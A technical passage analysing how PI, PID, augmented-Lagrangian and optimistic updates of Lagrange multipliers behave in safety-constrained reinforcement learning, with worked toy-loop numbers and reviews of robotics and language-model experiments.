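θ̈ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)θ̇ + ρg∇g = 0

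The forcing term is unchanged, but the damping matrix now includes β∇g∇gᵀ. For any velocity v, this addition contributes β(∇gᵀv)², which is never negative, so it resists every movement that changes cost and has no effect on other movement. The proportional term therefore cannot stabilise a direction in which the objective has negative curvature and cost does not change. The quadratic penalty on violations in the augmented Lagrangian adds similar damping.

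The toy loop becomes ẍ + (1 + K_P)ẋ + 5(x − 2) = 0, so K_P = 1 doubles the damping. In the actual discrete loop, with a dual step of 0.5, the share of a swing that survives one cycle falls from 49% to 9%. The first overshoot shrinks less, since the loop still starts far above the limit:

| | Integral only | With K_P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest λ | 2.82, at step 8 | 2.46, at step 5 |
| Lowest cost afterwards | 1.30 | 1.63 |
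| Highest cost in the second violation | 2.38 | 2.11 |

The proportional term lets λ start to fall while cost is still above the limit. At each update, λ changes by K_I times the violation plus K_P times the change in the violation. λ therefore falls when cost is dropping fast enough to reach the limit within K_P/K_I updates at its current pace. In the toy loop this ratio is 2, so λ begins to fall when cost is two updates away from the limit. The ratio does not depend on the units of cost, so it is useful for comparing published settings.

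The derivative term acts on acceleration instead. With strength γ, it changes the toy equation to

(1 + γ)ẍ + ẋ + 5(x − 2) = 0

The derivative term acts like extra mass on a spring, making the oscillations slower but also longer to die out. At γ = 1, 37% of an oscillation's amplitude remains after each cycle, compared with 24% in the original continuous equation. Because the algorithm ignores falling costs, it adds this mass only while cost rises. The derivative term is therefore best understood as a way to slow rises in cost, while the proportional term damps the oscillations.

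### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move around an arena and incur costs for touching hazards. They set the cost limit per episode at 25 for a simple point robot, 50 for a car, and 50 on one task and 200 on another for the four-legged Doggo. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and each iteration collected about 13,300 steps, or roughly 13 episodes. A full run of 40 million steps had about 3,000 iterations.

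"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" compares proportional gains K_P of 0, 0.25 and 1 over several orders of magnitude of the integral gain K_I, with four runs per setting. Its main measure sums the amount by which each iteration's average cost exceeds the limit, counting compliant iterations as zero. Adding proportional control reduced this total on all four tasks for K_I below 0.1. On the harder of the Doggo robot's goal tasks, it also gave combinations of high return and low violation that no integral-only setting reached.

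Fast integral control (K_I = 0.1) removed the cost oscillations but lowered reward. It made λ/(1 + λ), the share of the policy update that goes to reducing cost, swing so widely that many updates trained the policy almost entirely on reward or almost entirely on cost. PI control with K_I = 0.001 kept this share fairly steady despite noisy costs, and the agent kept learning from reward at every iteration.

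Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on Doggo's button task. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit midway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit.

They also showed that good gains depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times as large, λ and all the gains must be ten times as large to produce the same training run. They fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With this scaling, point-robot runs with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 were nearly identical.

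### Fixed multipliers and a less favourable test

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The results here come from the first version of the paper, released in October 2025, and not the March 2026 revision. They used four navigation tasks for a point robot from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25.

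The first part of the study trained agents with λ held fixed, at 25 values per task with 10 random seeds each. Spoor and colleagues call the resulting plot of final return and cost against λ a λ-profile. The best λ is where the cost curve crosses the limit. It varied between tasks with no pattern a developer could use to guess it, and return kept falling as λ rose above it. Finding the best fixed value took 250 training runs per task. The profiles support the earlier argument for adapting λ.

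Gradient ascent on λ (ordinary dual ascent) matched the best fixed value on two tasks and earned a higher return on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to how the agents learn. An agent with a fixed penalty is cautious from the start, whereas one with an adaptive λ first learns to earn reward and then corrects its violations. Allowing some early violations may therefore improve the final policy, which is acceptable in a simulator but harder to justify if tool calls have real effects.

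The second part compared gradient ascent with PI control, using six seeds. The violation columns show the share of time steps over the limit after a run first reached that limit.

| Task | Best return, gradient ascent | Best return, PI | Violations, gradient ascent | Violations, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | limit never reached | 47.3% | limit never reached |
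| Button | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PI control made λ smoother on every task but was clearly better overall on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID needs careful tuning and can't simply be swapped in, while Stooke and colleagues had presented it as more robust to the choice of settings.

The gains explain much of the disagreement. Spoor and colleagues tested only one combination, K_P = K_I = 0.0001. If an agent's cost stays at 50, twice the limit, the proportional term adds a constant 0.0025 to λ, and the integral term adds another 0.0025 with each update. At that rate, λ would take 400 updates, or 8 million steps, to reach 1. Gradient ascent used a step size of 0.035, so the plain rule would add 0.875 per update at the same cost. If the code used the Adam optimiser, whose first steps are about as large as the step size, each of those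 steps would add about 0.035, which is still 14 times what the integral term adds.

In the later test, K_P/K_I was 1, so λ would start to fall only when cost was within one update of the limit. Stooke and colleagues used K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.001, a ratio of 1,000. The later test therefore mostly compared fast and slow integral control, and it does not show how well a substantial proportional term works. A slow integral would explain both the smooth λ and the failure to reach the limit on the Goal task.

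Other differences also favour the earlier result. Stooke and colleagues tuned their gains by hand. They also counted all violations from the start of training, whereas the table's violation shares exclude the time before a run first reached the limit. Spoor and colleagues did not rescale rewards, so the same gains had different effects on different tasks. Still, a developer who copies gains from another project faces the same problem, and the result from Spoor and colleagues shows how badly that can turn out.

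Tuning is harder when several constraints affect one policy. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID on such a task, with coefficients similar to those of Stooke and colleagues. Only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept costs fairly steady at their limits. Each of the paper's curves averages over the settings of the other two gains, so it can hide a good combination. A developer without time to search for one would get results close to that average.

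### What batch noise does to each term

The integral term adds K_I times each batch's sampling error to a running total. The proportional term adds K_P times the latest sampling error directly to λ and removes it one update later. For the agent with a 5% violation limit and 64 episodes per batch, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. With K_P = 3, sampling error in the proportional term alone moves λ by about 0.08 in a typical update, even if the policy has not changed.

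In the toy loop with 32 episodes per batch, where the measured cost has a standard error of 0.25, the results are:

| Standard deviation | Integral only | With K_P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Change in λ from one update to the next | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| True cost | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The proportional term leaves the overall spread of λ almost unchanged but replaces slow swings with fast jitter. The policy's true cost varies less because each update moves it only a tenth of the way towards the cost it would reach if λ stayed fixed, so the jitter mostly averages out. In this model, noise is therefore not a reason to avoid a moderate K_P.

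A language model may not average out jitter in λ as well. Each batch contains different tasks, so a λ that is briefly too high penalises whatever risky behaviour those tasks involved too heavily. A PPO update can also take several gradient steps with the same λ. The low returns under Stooke and colleagues' fast integral control show that rapid changes in λ can do harm even when average cost looks fine.

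The derivative term handles noise worse. It takes the difference between two noisy averages, whose errors combine to a standard deviation of √2σ if each has a standard deviation of σ. Half of these differences are negative when the true cost is constant, and the floor turns them into zeros. The positive half remains, with an average over all updates of

√2σ/√(2π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

Noise therefore raises λ by about 0.56·K_D·σ on average. With K_D = 10 and σ = 2.7 percentage points, this increase is 0.15. The integral term can cancel it by settling 0.15 lower, but only if it would otherwise be at least 0.15. If the right λ is 0.05, the integral term cannot fall far enough, and the agent ends up too cautious. A smaller batch makes σ larger, so it raises the average penalty as well as the noise.

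### Smoothing and its delay

Stooke and colleagues smoothed both new terms with an exponential moving average, which keeps a fraction a of the old value and adds a fraction 1 − a of the new one. With independent errors, this reduces the standard deviation of the noise to √((1 − a)/(1 + a)) of its original size. It also makes the average measurement a/(1 − a) updates old. In the toy loop with K_P = 1, smoothing the proportional term has these effects:

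| Coefficient a | Average delay (updates) | Noise remaining in the term | Swing left after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 58% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 16% | 51% |

With a coefficient of 0.95, the value that Stooke and colleagues used, the proportional term no longer damps the toy loop. The signal is delayed by 19 updates, and the loop's cycle lasts only about 28, so most of the swing is over before the signal arrives. The coefficient suited their robots because 19 updates is a tiny part of a 3,000-update run, but it is almost a quarter of an 80-update language-model run. Copying the value from a robotics library could remove the main benefit of PI control without any obvious sign of a fault.

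Their derivative term smooths the cost with a coefficient of 0.9 and compares the result with its value 15 iterations earlier. This reduces the upward push caused by noise from 0.56·K_D·σ to about 0.12·K_D·σ. It also makes the signal from a steady rise in cost 15 times as large, so the rise is easier to distinguish from noise. However, the trend being measured is more than 16 updates old on average.

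OmniSafe, which Spoor and colleagues used, implements the same scheme and leaves the integral term unsmoothed, which avoids extra delay. The library's stored costs start at zero, which prolongs the false rise at the start of a run. With a coefficient of 0.95 and a delay of 10 updates, a constant cost of 50 appears to have risen by 20 at the tenth update. This is harmless at K_D = 0, the value in Spoor and colleagues' runs, but a large K_D would add a penalty at the start of training even though the cost had not risen.

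Proportional control still helps when costs arrive late. With two extra updates of delay, the toy loop's swings grow to 172% of their previous size each cycle under integral control alone, but shrink to 66% with K_P = 1. But delay also lowers the largest stable K_P. With a very small integral gain, the loop becomes unstable at K_P = 10 without extra delay and at about K_P = 3.4 with four extra updates of delay, as in the coding agent with 128 episodes in progress.

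### nuPI and its successors

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, studied a PI controller called νPI, or nuPI, in which only the proportional term is smoothed. Writing e for the violation, one update is

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)e

λ ← λ₀ + κ_p ξ + κ_i × (sum of all violations so far)

A projection keeps λ nonnegative for inequality constraints. With ν = 0 this is ordinary PI control.

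The fairness experiment shows the effect of noise most clearly. A small neural network was trained to predict high incomes at the same rate for ten demographic groups. With ν = 0, the proportional term amplified fluctuations in the constraints and made the multipliers unstable, and larger values of κ_p made them less stable still. With ν = 0.99, the multipliers settled faster than under gradient ascent, and training accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 89% for gradient ascent. Both methods ended with a maximum violation of about 1.7%.

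The fluctuations came from the network, which trained on small batches and changed between constraint measurements. Sampling error in the measurements did not contribute, because the multiplier update used the whole training set once per epoch. Language-model training has both sources of noise. It also cannot easily tolerate ν = 0.99, which corresponds to an average delay of 99 updates.

Another experiment limited an image classifier to 30% of its connections in each layer. Gradient ascent overshot, leaving layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, while nuPI kept every layer within 2 points of it. Test accuracy was 84.1% with gradient ascent and 86.2% with nuPI. Overshoot fell steadily as κ_p increased, until κ_p was high enough that the network finished slightly over the limit. This makes κ_p easier to tune than a step size, since a developer can keep halving the interval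 between a value that is too low and one that is too high. However, the constraint depended only on the network's parameters, so it was much less noisy than an agent's cost.

Sohrabi and colleagues also prove that ordinary momentum is a special case of nuPI with a negative κ_p. Momentum on λ therefore makes λ rise faster when violations are shrinking, the opposite of damping. A developer can introduce this effect by accident by giving λ the same optimiser as the policy.

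Later methods modify this control approach. *SPPID* (2026) uses full PID control for equality constraints and PI control with anti-windup for inequality constraints. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) integrates the difference between the multiplier applied to the policy after projection and the stored multiplier, instead of the raw violation.

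*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises PID for its sensitivity to gains and its delayed response to noisy costs. The proposed method estimates the unknown influences on cost as a single disturbance and adjusts λ to cancel it. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to d. The paper reports up to 74% fewer violations on robot benchmarks, with competitive reward.

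The paper's final formula for λ has proportional, integral and derivative terms, whose gains are all computed from three new parameters. Once the target has reached d, the method is PID control with linked gains. The moving target may therefore explain much of the improvement, and a developer could add one to ordinary PI control. The paper gives a lower bound for one parameter, the observer gain, to replace trial and error. But the bound depends on how strongly the unknown disturbance varies, which a developer would have to estimate. Raising the observer gain also puts more weight on changes in cost, which are the part of the update most exposed to batch noise.

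### PI and PID control in language-model training

The closest example in a language-model agent is *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the delivery company Meituan. The paper trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to handle food-delivery complaints in conversations of up to 15 rounds with simulated customers. The cost was the share of conversations in which the agent gave a voucher, with a limit of 30%. Training used GRPO with groups of four and a batch size of 128.

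On the harder set of customers, the 7-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Multiplier | Voucher rate | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Simple error-based update | 34.5% | not given |
| PID | 30.8% | 2.74 |

PID came closest to the limit and had the highest satisfaction of the versions with a reported score. But with the easier customers, the same PID-trained model gave vouchers in 34.6% of conversations, about as far over the limit as the simple update was with the harder ones. The 14-billion-parameter model was under 30% with both groups of customers. A voucher rate of 30% measured over 128 independent conversations would have a standard error of 4.1 points, slightly more than the difference between PID and the simple update. The paper repeats the evaluation three times but does not compare several training runs, so it is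 at best moderate evidence for PID.

Gao and colleagues' published formula also differs from Stooke and colleagues' algorithm because it adds the three PID terms to the *previous* λ instead of setting λ equal to their sum. Since λ then accumulates all three terms, the term labelled proportional acts as an integral term and the one labelled derivative acts as a proportional term. The integral term becomes a sum of sums, which adds still more lag. In the toy loop with K_P = 0.5 and K_D = 0, any K_I above 0.025 makes the oscillations grow. A comment in OmniSafe's code contains the same kind of formula, although the code below it sets λ directly. It is worth checking which version produced published gains before reusing them.

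*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used PI control on a larger scale but for a different quantity. Its controller keeps the policy's entropy, a measure of the randomness of its word choices, near a target by changing the weights of good and bad answers to mathematics problems. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, it held entropy at the target. When the model learned from answers written by an older policy, proportional control alone left entropy persistently off target, and PI control removed this error. Average accuracy in that setting was 49.3% with plain GRPO, 52.2% with proportional control and 54.7% with PI control.

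This suggests that PI control is practical in language-model training, even with somewhat old data. However, entropy is much easier to measure than a violation rate, because each batch had 4,096 answers and every token in them contributed to the measurement. A batch of 64 agent episodes may contain only three violations. Neither project controlled a learned safety cost.

### An order for tuning when updates are expensive

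The following order is an inference from the analysis above, and no published experiment has tested it on a language-model agent. It uses the 5% limit and 64-episode batches, and assumes the agent starts with violations in 20% of episodes and the right λ is around 0.5.

1. *Measure the noise.* The spread of costs within a few batches gives σ without extra training, if the calculation treats episodes on the same prompt as a group. Here it is about 2.7 percentage points at the limit for independent episodes.

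2. *Set K_I from the number of updates available.* At the initial excess of 15 points, K_I = 0.33 would bring the integral term to 0.5 in ten updates. The value must also stay below the point where delay makes the loop unstable, so a run with old costs needs a smaller one.

3. *Raise K_P until noise becomes the limit.* If typical noise in λ should stay below 0.1, K_P can be at most 0.1/0.027, or about 3.7. A value of 3 gives a ratio K_P/K_I of 9, so λ begins to fall when cost is on course to reach the limit within nine updates.

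4. *Smooth the proportional term only if this K_P is too small to damp the swings.* A coefficient of 0.5 costs one update of delay and removes about 40% of the noise. Heavier smoothing makes sense only if one swing lasts many times longer than the delay.

5. *Leave K_D at zero at first.* A derivative term is worth trying if cost repeatedly shoots up through the limit and batches are large enough to show the rise before it gets there.

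A developer can do part of this tuning without new episodes by feeding the recorded costs of an earlier run through the controller with different gains. The replay shows how much noise would reach λ and whether the start-up values cause a jump. It cannot show how the policy would have responded, so choosing between two plausible values of K_P still requires at least one new run with each.

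## Augmented Lagrangian and optimistic updates

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on constraint violations to the ordinary Lagrangian. The penalty affects the policy in the same iteration as the violation, before λ has fully adjusted, so it damps the oscillation. In most training code it works like the proportional term in PI control, and it has the same weakness, since batch noise directly affects the policy update. Some theorems about these methods guarantee that the final policy converges, but they assume more accurate cost estimates or many more policy updates than are feasible in a run with long episodes.

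### The effective multiplier

Write g for the violation J_C − d. If cost had to equal the limit exactly, the augmented Lagrangian would be J_R − λg − (c/2)g², where c is a positive penalty coefficient. An upper limit needs a one-sided version, because an agent should not pay a penalty for having a low cost. The standard derivation adds a slack variable s ≥ 0, the unused room under the limit, and requires g + s = 0. For a given policy, the best slack is max(0, −g − λ/c). Substituting it gives

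L_c(π, λ) = J_R(π) − (1/2c)[max(0, λ + cg)² − λ²]

The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇L_c = ∇J_R − max(0, λ + c(J_C − d))∇J_C

This is the usual policy update, reward minus a weight times cost, except that the weight is now the effective multiplier max(0, λ + c(J_C − d)).

In the coding-agent example from the PID section, dual ascent sets λ to 0.5 after a batch that is 0.25 over the limit. With c = 1, the effective multiplier is 0.75, and the extra 0.25 disappears as soon as a batch is back at the limit, as it does with K_P = 1.

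The table shows how this affects the overshoot in the toy loop, which starts at a cost of 3 with λ = 0. The cost limit is 2, and the right λ is 1. Here each iteration updates λ first, as in the coding-agent iteration, and then updates the policy using the effective multiplier. The last column gives the long-run standard deviation of the policy's true cost when each measurement averages 32 episodes, ignoring the floor at zero.

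| c | First effective multiplier | Highest λ | Lowest cost | Spread of true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.44 | 1.52 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 15.5 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.49 |

Setting c = 3 nearly eliminates the overshoot. At c = 9, cost comes within 0.05 of the limit after one update, but λ then takes about 14 updates to halve its remaining distance from 1, because the violations that drive it are small. At c = 15, the first policy update overshoots by itself, and above about 19 the loop is unstable. Noise also limits how large c can be, since the true cost varies about twice as much at c = 9 as at c = 3.

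The penalty can also stabilise solutions that are unstable for every value of λ. Suppose the toy reward were x²/2 − x, so that each extra unit of cost earned more than the last. With a limit of 2, the best nearby policy is still x = 2, and the matching λ is 1. But reward minus λ times cost is then x²/2 − 2x, which has its minimum at 2, so the policy moves away from the limit. Subtracting (c/2)(x − 2)² with c above 1 turns that minimum into a maximum. An agent might face a similar problem if a risky shortcut pays off only when used consistently.

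### Optimistic ascent and PI control

Optimistic ascent changes the multiplier update instead of the policy's objective. It adds a multiple ω of the latest change in the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + αg_t + ω(g_t − g_{t−1}))

The name comes from treating the last change as a forecast of the next one.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that this is the augmented Lagrangian method in another form. For an equality constraint the core of the proof takes two lines. Let m_t = λ_t + cg_t be the effective multiplier at iteration t, where λ_t = λ_{t−1} + αg_t. Subtracting the same expression for the previous iteration gives

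m_t = m_{t−1} + αg_t + c(g_t − g_{t−1})

This is optimistic ascent with ω = c. In the PID section's terms, c and ω are both the proportional gain K_P, and the dual step α is the integral gain K_I. The two methods produce identical policies at every iteration if c stays constant and the starting multipliers differ by (c − α)g₀. The equivalence holds for any optimiser that uses only gradients, including Adam.

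An upper limit brings in the floor at zero, and the exact match fails because the two methods apply the floor in different places. Optimistic ascent applies it once, to the whole update. The augmented Lagrangian applies it to the effective multiplier, and its own gradient step for λ is

λ ← λ + α max(g, −λ/c)

When cost is far below the limit, this step shrinks λ by a fraction α/c per update, however low the cost is. With α = 0.1 and c = 1, λ takes about seven updates to halve. This slow decline does little harm because the effective multiplier is already zero. Without its derivative term, Stooke and colleagues' algorithm floors the accumulated violation and the total separately, so it exactly matches an effective multiplier built on ordinary dual ascent.

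For upper limits, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove a local equivalence: both methods are stable at the same solutions when ω = c. The result has these conditions:

- The reward and cost are twice differentiable functions of the policy's parameters, and the algorithm knows the cost and both gradients exactly.
- At the solution, either λ is positive and cost is at the limit, or λ is zero and cost is strictly below it. An agent that would sit exactly at the limit without any penalty does not qualify.

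If ω is large enough and the step sizes are small, optimistic ascent then converges to any solution that also meets two standard conditions. With a single active constraint, the first condition is that some change in the parameters would change the cost, and the second is that the penalised objective curves downward along directions that leave the cost unchanged.

#### What follows for tuning

A larger ω makes more solutions stable, and above some finite value it removes the oscillation near a solution. If ω is too large, the problem becomes ill-conditioned, meaning some errors shrink much more slowly than others, as λ did in the toy loop at c = 9. The best value depends on the solution, which the developer does not know in advance.

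Because c and K_P have the same effect, the noise limit of about 3.7 from the PID tuning example also applies to c. Using both methods at once only adds more of the same damping. For equality constraints, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the coefficients add, so code that combines c = 3 with ω = 3 behaves as if it had a single coefficient of 6.

They also suggest borrowing the schedules that augmented Lagrangian software uses to raise c during a run. In a one-variable test without noise, their rule doubled ω whenever the violation had not fallen by at least 1% since the previous step, unless the violation was already tiny. The schedule reduced the multiplier's overshoot, and the variable reached its solution without overshooting.

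The same rule would work badly with small batches. If a policy's cost stays constant above its limit, noise alone will make each measured violation higher than the last about half the time. The rule would then double c roughly every second update, increasing it 32-fold in ten updates. A schedule for agent training would have to compare averages over many batches, and a fixed c is probably safer in a run of 80 updates.

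#### Several policy steps per batch

The equivalence also assumes one gradient step per multiplier update, but PPO usually takes several steps on each batch. With optimistic ascent, λ stays fixed during those steps, so only the first step matches the augmented Lagrangian, whose penalty should shrink as the policy's cost falls. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in this case.

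For a language-model agent, switching the objective is not enough to get the extra stability, because after the first gradient step the policy has changed but the measured violation still describes the old one. Code that calculates the effective multiplier once per batch and keeps it fixed reduces to PI control. The trainer would need new episodes after each step, or importance weights on the old ones, which have the noise problem described earlier.

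### Bias from using one batch twice

The gradient of the penalty is c(J_C − d)∇J_C, and the trainer has to estimate both J_C and ∇J_C. If both estimates come from the same episodes, their errors are correlated, so the product is biased even when each estimate is unbiased.

Let C be the cost of one episode and G its contribution to the estimated cost gradient, which is C times the gradient of the episode's log-probability. With N independent episodes, the average of the product is

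(J_C − d)∇J_C + Cov(C, G)/N

A batch that happens to contain many violations has a high measured cost and more episodes that push the policy away from violations, so the strongest penalties coincide with the largest cost gradients.

For a cost of 0 or 1 with violation rate p, the covariance is (1 − p)∇J_C. The bias therefore points in the same direction as the cost gradient and increases the effective multiplier by c(1 − p)/N. At p = 5% and c = 3, the increase is 0.045 with 64 episodes and 0.36 with eight. Subtracting the average cost as a baseline changes 1 − p to 1 − 2p, which makes little difference here. λ can cancel the bias by settling lower, as long as the correct λ is at least as large as the increase.

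PI control has the same bias, and so does plain dual ascent if it updates λ using the same batch that then trains the policy. For dual ascent, the dual step α replaces c, so the bias is usually small.

The bias is more troublesome with a summed cost because it adds a penalty of c(C² − J_C·C)/N to each episode, which is not equivalent to a larger λ. In the earlier example, episodes averaged 0.24 unsafe calls and a few contained 20. With c = 1 and a batch of 64 episodes, the expected extra penalty is 6.2 for a 20-call episode and 0.012 for a one-call episode. A developer might want to punish extreme episodes more heavily, but that penalty should not depend on the batch size. Capping the cost of each episode reduces the effect.

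#### Separate batches

The simplest remedy is to estimate the violation from one half of the batch and the cost gradient from the other. The errors are then independent, which removes the bias. With 64 episodes, the standard error of the violation rises from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points because only 32 episodes contribute. The trainer can still use all the data by swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

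The trainer can waste even less with a finer split, in which it computes each episode's contribution to the gradient using the violation measured on all the other episodes. In GRPO, that measurement should leave out every attempt at the same task, since those attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

#### Earlier data

The trainer can instead estimate the violation from the previous batch and the gradient from the current one. This needs no extra episodes, but the penalty responds one update late. In the toy loop, the largest stable c falls from about 19 to 9.5, although c = 3 still damps the loop well. An average over several earlier batches would be less noisy but more out of date. If episodes already arrive four updates late, separate batches are the better choice.

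Neither remedy removes the bias that the floor at zero introduces into both λ and the effective multiplier. Suppose an agent's violation rate is exactly at the 5% limit and it needs no penalty. With c = 3 and 64 episodes per batch, the effective multiplier still averages about 0.03, even if λ stays at zero. This bias shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

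### Last-iterate convergence with the augmented Lagrangian

Plain dual ascent often has a convergence guarantee only for the average of all the policies in a run. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for the final policy. Its method holds λ fixed and trains the policy until the augmented Lagrangian is close to its maximum, then updates λ once and repeats.

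In round t, the policy must score within an amount proportional to 1/t² of the best possible value. After T rounds, the final policy's loss of reward and its constraint violation are both at most of order 1/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Round t needs about t² policy gradient evaluations, which brings the total to order 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as much computation.

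A short run can complete only a few rounds of this schedule. Even if round t needed exactly t² policy updates, the first five rounds would use 55, and an 80-update run would end during the sixth. The real requirement is larger because of the constants in the proof, which grow with the length of the task.

The cost and reward estimates would also have to become more accurate. The theorem assumes exact gradients. In a real run, just checking that a policy with a 50% success rate is within 1/t² of its target would require a standard error of 1/t², which takes 2,500 episodes in round 10 and 40,000 in round 20. A coding agent with 32 episodes per batch could not meet the condition beyond the first few rounds.

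One of the proof's assumptions fails for such an agent at any budget. Every state must have some chance of being the starting state of an episode, but a coding agent's state is the whole transcript so far, and its episodes always start at the prompt. The main theorem covers policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. An extension covers simple policies with a fixed set of features, but their approximation error must shrink as ε¹⁶.

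The experiments give some support to the augmented Lagrangian method. In a small grid world, it converged smoothly while an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating. Two earlier methods with last-iterate guarantees also converged without visible oscillation. The regularised method of Müller and colleagues did not reach the best policy, even though Lu and colleagues tuned every method with a grid search.

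The advantage was smaller with more realistic policies. In a version of the grid world where the policy used 60 features, PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier performed about as well as the new method, even though it has no guarantee. The new method also performed about as well as standard baselines on three simulated robot tasks. The paper therefore supports the claim that the augmented Lagrangian can be stable more strongly than the claim that it beats well-tuned dual ascent.

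### Optimistic updates for language models

Li and colleagues, whose example of a spiralling last iterate appeared earlier, designed their method for language models. Each iteration first makes a provisional update to both the policy and λ. It then returns to the original policy and λ and makes the actual updates, using the provisional λ to train the policy and the provisional policy's cost to update λ.

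They prove that the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration, which is much faster than the rate for the augmented Lagrangian. The proof requires a penalty for drifting from a reference model, bounded scores, and some policy that meets every constraint with a margin. It also requires solving each policy update exactly over all possible response distributions, which no one can do for a real language model.

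A second result covers neural networks trained with approximate updates. The final policy then reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the error in each policy update. The theorem still updates λ with the exact average cost, so its guarantee does not cover batch noise in the measured cost. If the judge had a steady bias, the policy would still converge, but to the wrong violation rate.

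The bound on the neighbourhood's size also includes terms proportional to 1/p_min and 1/p_min², where p_min is the smallest probability that the model gives to any allowed response. Even if a model chose between two equally likely tokens at each step, any particular 100-token response would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. This makes the bound far too large to be useful for a real training run, let alone one with 50 tool calls per episode.

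#### The two-action example

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that has only two possible responses. The better-rewarded response is unsafe, and the constraint caps its probability at 30%. With policy and dual step sizes of 0.6, ordinary primal-dual updates oscillate without settling, while the optimistic version converges.

Ordinary updates can still converge in this example. Near the solution, the policy's log-odds and λ behave like the toy loop, with a little curvature from the drift penalty. By the same stability calculation, simultaneous updates converge for any dual step below about 0.24. Optimistic updates allow a larger step, which helps when the developer cannot find the right step in advance.

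#### The 7-billion-parameter experiment

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on about 27,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released for Safe RLHF. Li and colleagues chose aggressive settings, including a dual step of 0.5, to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended with worse safety. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored better on helpfulness and safety.

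The code is simpler than the algorithm in the theorem. It trains the policy with ordinary PPO and applies optimism only to the multiplier, replacing the latest violation g_t with

2g_t − g_{t−1} = g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1})

This is optimistic ascent with ω equal to the dual step, or PI control with K_P = K_I. The experiment is therefore evidence that a modest proportional term helps with a learned cost model, but it does not test the full two-sided method. The code also updates the logarithm of λ, so the same violation moves λ further when λ is large.

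In the toy loop with a dual step of 0.5 and λ updated first, setting K_P = K_I reduces the share of a swing that remains after one cycle from 23% to 10%. With c = 3, the loop hardly oscillates. A developer who uses optimistic updates may therefore want ω to be several times the dual step, if the measurements are not too noisy. Even when ω equals the dual step, the corrected violation has 2.2 times the standard deviation of a single measurement, assuming errors in successive batches are independent.

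The experiment used the same reward and cost models to train and grade the policy, so it could not detect unsafe responses that the cost model misses. Because the settings were meant to destabilise the ordinary method, the comparison does not show how much optimistic updates would help if both methods were well tuned. The responses were also single-turn, so each cost described a recent policy.

### Corrections tested outside language models

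A single λ weights cost equally in every state. Some robotics methods instead train a neural network that gives each state x its own multiplier λ(x). The goal is to keep the agent safe whichever state it starts in, not just on average.

These networks oscillate more than a single multiplier does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the way networks generalise. Raising λ(x) near a hazard also raises it in similar states that are safe. Once the policy learns to avoid the hazard, the network trains mostly on other states and can lose the penalty it had learned for the hazard. Gradient ascent on the network's weights also changes λ(x) by a different amount than dual ascent prescribes.

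Their method adds the quadratic penalty, so the policy responds to a violation before the network does. It also replaces gradient ascent with ordinary regression. With F(x) as the predicted future cost from state x and ρ as the penalty coefficient, the network learns to match the target

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

The network takes several small steps towards this target after a set number of policy updates. The coefficient ρ grows when violations remain large, up to a fixed cap. Zhang and colleagues report better safety, higher return and steadier training than earlier methods.

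The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the target exactly and that each policy update finds the true optimum. It also assumes that the reward is concave and the cost is convex as functions of the policy, which does not generally hold for neural network policies.

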